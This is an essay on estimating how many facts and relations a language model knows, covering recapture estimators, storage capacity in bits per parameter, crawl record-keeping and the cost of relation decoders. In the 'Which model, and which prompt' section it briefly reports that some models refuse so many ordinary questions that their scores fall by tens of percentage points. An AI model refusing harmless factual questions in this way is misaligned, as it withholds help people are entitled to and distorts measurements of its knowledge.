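Here $D$ is the number of distinct names, $f_1$ is the number of those that appeared in only one run, and $T$ is the sum of the number of names in each run. Ten runs of the invented model with 4,200 names would yield about 3,084 distinct names, 1,240 of them in only one run, and $T$ would be 11,200. The estimate is then about 3,470, which is still too low but much closer to 4,200 than 1,867 is.

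Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, tried this estimator and several others on Wikidata. They treated each month as a catch and counted an item as caught if an edit that month mentioned it. They had to assume that edits were independent and that an item's chance of being mentioned stayed constant. They also restricted the method to classes of fixed size, such as the municipalities of the Czech Republic. Some estimators overestimated the total when volunteers added many items at once. According to Razniewski and colleagues, the estimates converged to the true number for five of the eight classes tested.

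Crawls avoid one of these difficulties because a model's parameters can stay fixed between runs. But no one knows the true number of relations in a commercial model, so researchers can't check a crawl's estimate against it. They could test the method with little compute by training a small model on a known set of relations, crawling it, and comparing the estimate with the number in that set.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, have already applied a refined Good-Turing estimator to language models. Their method, KnowSum, repeatedly prompts a model for items of one kind, discards unverified items, merges different names for the same item, and estimates how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. For theorems, they made 30,000 requests for 20 theorems each. GPT-4o named 702 genuine theorems, fewer than the 868 from the older GPT-3.5, but its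 estimated total was higher (1,189 against 1,064). They conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, although 21 of the 36 shares they report for mathematics and diseases are above 50%.

Some of the totals are too low to be complete. KnowSum estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows 201 theorems, but a model of that quality could surely discuss many more if asked about them by name. The method also relies on outside references to verify and merge names, for example by counting two names as the same theorem if they lead to the same web page. There is no such reference for relations that Wikidata lacks, which are the ones a mapmaker would most like to count.

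### How many facts would fit

A model's size sets an upper limit on the number of facts it can store. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves a version of this by counting. A model with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bW}$ possible settings. If each of $K$ questions can have any of $V$ answers, there are $V^K$ possible sets of facts, and a model able to store any of them needs a different setting for each. Therefore

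$$2^{bW} \geq V^K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad K \leq \frac{bW}{\log_2 V}$$

An institution's founding year is one of about 500 plausible years, so $\log_2 V$ is about 9 bits, as Li calculates. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters could then hold at most about 12 billion such facts.

Trained models store much less than 16 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured about 2 bits per parameter once each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

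The newest measurement, from October 2026, is close to the figure from the biographies. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise a set of random triples perfectly. On the six largest datasets, the models stored 2.04–2.19 bits per parameter. The number of triples a model could memorise grew exponentially with the length of its vectors, and vectors of only 19 numbers were enough for 49,920 triples. But every entity needs its own vector, and at that size these vectors made up 99% of the parameters.

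The next table shows how many nine-bit facts a model with 7 billion parameters could hold under different assumptions. All but the first row use measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li.

| Training | Bits per parameter | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 2.8 billion |
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 | 1.6 billion |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 | 780 million |
| Parameters rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 540 million |
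| Each fact appears 100 times, with seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 39 million |

The last row may be the most realistic for obscure facts, because they appear rarely and much of the web is junk for learning them. But when Allen-Zhu and Li put a marker, similar to the name of a reliable website, in front of the useful text, the loss caused by junk fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, because training discourages pure memorisation and structured knowledge takes up much of the space. This is a theoretical argument rather than a measurement, but it also supports a low figure.

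Estimates of the model size needed to store Wikidata also depend heavily on training. Choosing one of Wikidata's 113 million entities takes about 27 bits, so a model that stores 2 bits per parameter would need about 22 billion parameters to hold its 1.62 billion statements. Li cites a 2024 estimate of about 1,000 billion parameters, which assumes that the model goes through the facts 100 times. Basareh and colleagues attribute such high estimates to short training and partly tuned settings. They trained their own models on each fact up to 40,000 times, so their figure is better evidence of what a transformer can store than of what a commercial model has learned from the web.

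By the same calculation, storing the 38.4 million triples in GPTKB 2.0 would take only about half a billion parameters. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5.1, but it is almost certainly much larger. The model therefore has room for far more facts than the crawl found, although much of that room must go to grammar and practical skills.

None of this sets a useful limit on the number of relations. A model that can add does not have to store separate facts for *number plus 6*. Basareh and colleagues also found that once a dataset had a few hundred facts, a narrower model was enough if some facts followed from others through symmetry or a chain of two relations. A model can therefore gain relations using much less capacity than it would need for the same number of unconnected facts.

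### Ordinary words and other languages

A survey with a fixed list of subjects has no queue to fill up, so it doesn't need to be limited to named entities as a crawl is. Researchers could draw 10,000 nouns, verbs and adjectives at random from a dictionary and ask a model once what it knows about each. This should bring out relations such as parts, causes and opposites, which the hand-made lists cover with a few entries each. KnowSum shows that repeated questioning also works for some subjects other than people, places and organisations, such as diseases.

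Covering multiple languages is harder. The Babylon crawls in ten languages are a start, but they covered only one narrow topic. A full survey would ask the same questions in each language and then merge the relation names across languages. Translating every name into English first would hide distinctions that English lacks, such as Latin's separate words for a paternal and a maternal uncle. It would be safer to merge relations only when the model gives the same objects for the same subjects in both languages, though gaps in its recall would sometimes leave identical relations unmerged.

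### Which model, and which prompt

A map should identify the model more precisely than by its name. Li cites a test in which 11 of 31 online services offering Llama models gave measurably different answers from the original files released by Meta. One possible reason is that providers round a model's parameters to save memory. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did not reduce stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Two crawls of models with the same name could therefore differ because one provider's copy has lost facts. Safety training matters too, because according to Li, some models refuse so many questions that their scores fall by tens of percentage points. In a crawl, those refusals would look like missing knowledge.

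The GPTKB project comes close to meeting this requirement, since its papers name the model and print the prompts. A complete record would add the provider, the date, the numerical precision and the rule for merging names. It would also keep the raw answers, so that others could apply a different rule without paying for the crawl again. Even with this record, others may be unable to repeat the work on a commercial model, because the company can withdraw it. Only a model with downloadable parameters can be preserved for later checks.

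### Joining the crawl to the internals

The requirements so far cover only the relations expressed in a model's outputs. To find out which of those relations the model also represents and uses, researchers would have to build a decoder for each one and test it with edits. Even the collection by Christ and colleagues does not include the edit tests.

Suppose that someone wanted a full decoder for each of the 207,633 relations in GPTKB 2.0, with vectors of 4,096 numbers as in GPT-J. The matrices alone would contain

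$$207{,}633 \times 4096^2 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{12}$$

numbers. That is 3.5 trillion, almost 600 times as many as GPT-J has parameters, and they would take up about 7 terabytes at two bytes each. Testing every decoder on every relation would require

$$207{,}633^2 \approx 4.3 \times 10^{10}$$

or 43 billion comparisons, since each pair needs a test in both directions.

These numbers are large but not prohibitive. With 20 test subjects per relation, the comparisons require about $2 \times 10^{20}$ multiplications, mostly to convert each result into a word. A single modern AI chip could do that in about two weeks. Building the decoders takes more work. The usual software computes a Jacobian one row at a time, so eight examples per relation would require 6.8 billion partial passes through the model.

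Finding the examples would be harder than doing the arithmetic. GPTKB 2.0 averages 185 triples per relation, but a few common relations account for a large share of them, and many rare ones probably have fewer than the eight that a decoder normally needs. Researchers would have to obtain more examples from the model and check that each one belongs to the relation. They would also have to start with a different model, because OpenAI has not released the parameters of GPT-5.1. Llama 3.3 70B is a possible choice, since it finished the Babylon crawl and anyone can download it. Its vectors have 8,192 numbers, so each matrix would be four times as large.

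Limiting each matrix's rank is one of several ways to reduce how many numbers are needed. A matrix with 100 independent directions needs 819,200 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the whole collection needs 170 billion. With two directions per matrix, the collection needs 3.4 billion, but many decoders would probably become less accurate.

Sharing matrices between relations, as in the compressed network by Christ and colleagues, saves far more. If eight weights per relation were still enough, 207,633 relations would need 1.7 million weights plus a shared part of under a million numbers. That assumption is very optimistic, because the original network covered only dozens of relations. But some compression must be possible, because Jacobian decoders are calculated entirely from the model and the examples, so together they can't contain more information than those do.

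Most of the 43 billion comparisons are also unnecessary. Comparing each relation only with the 20 whose names are most similar would take about 4 million comparisons. This would find most duplicates but miss surprising overlaps, such as the one between superlatives and first letters. A random sample of pairs would show how common such overlaps are.

Sampling relations would reduce the work further, but it can answer only some questions. A random sample of 1,000 relations would require 16.8 billion numbers and a million comparisons. It would be almost useless for finding duplicates. Even if every relation had exactly one duplicate, the sample would contain both members of only about two of the more than 100,000 pairs. But it could estimate what share of the relations a model states also have a working decoder, and what share pass the editing test, each with a margin of error of about three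 percentage points. Rare relations with too few examples would have to count as untested rather than as failures.
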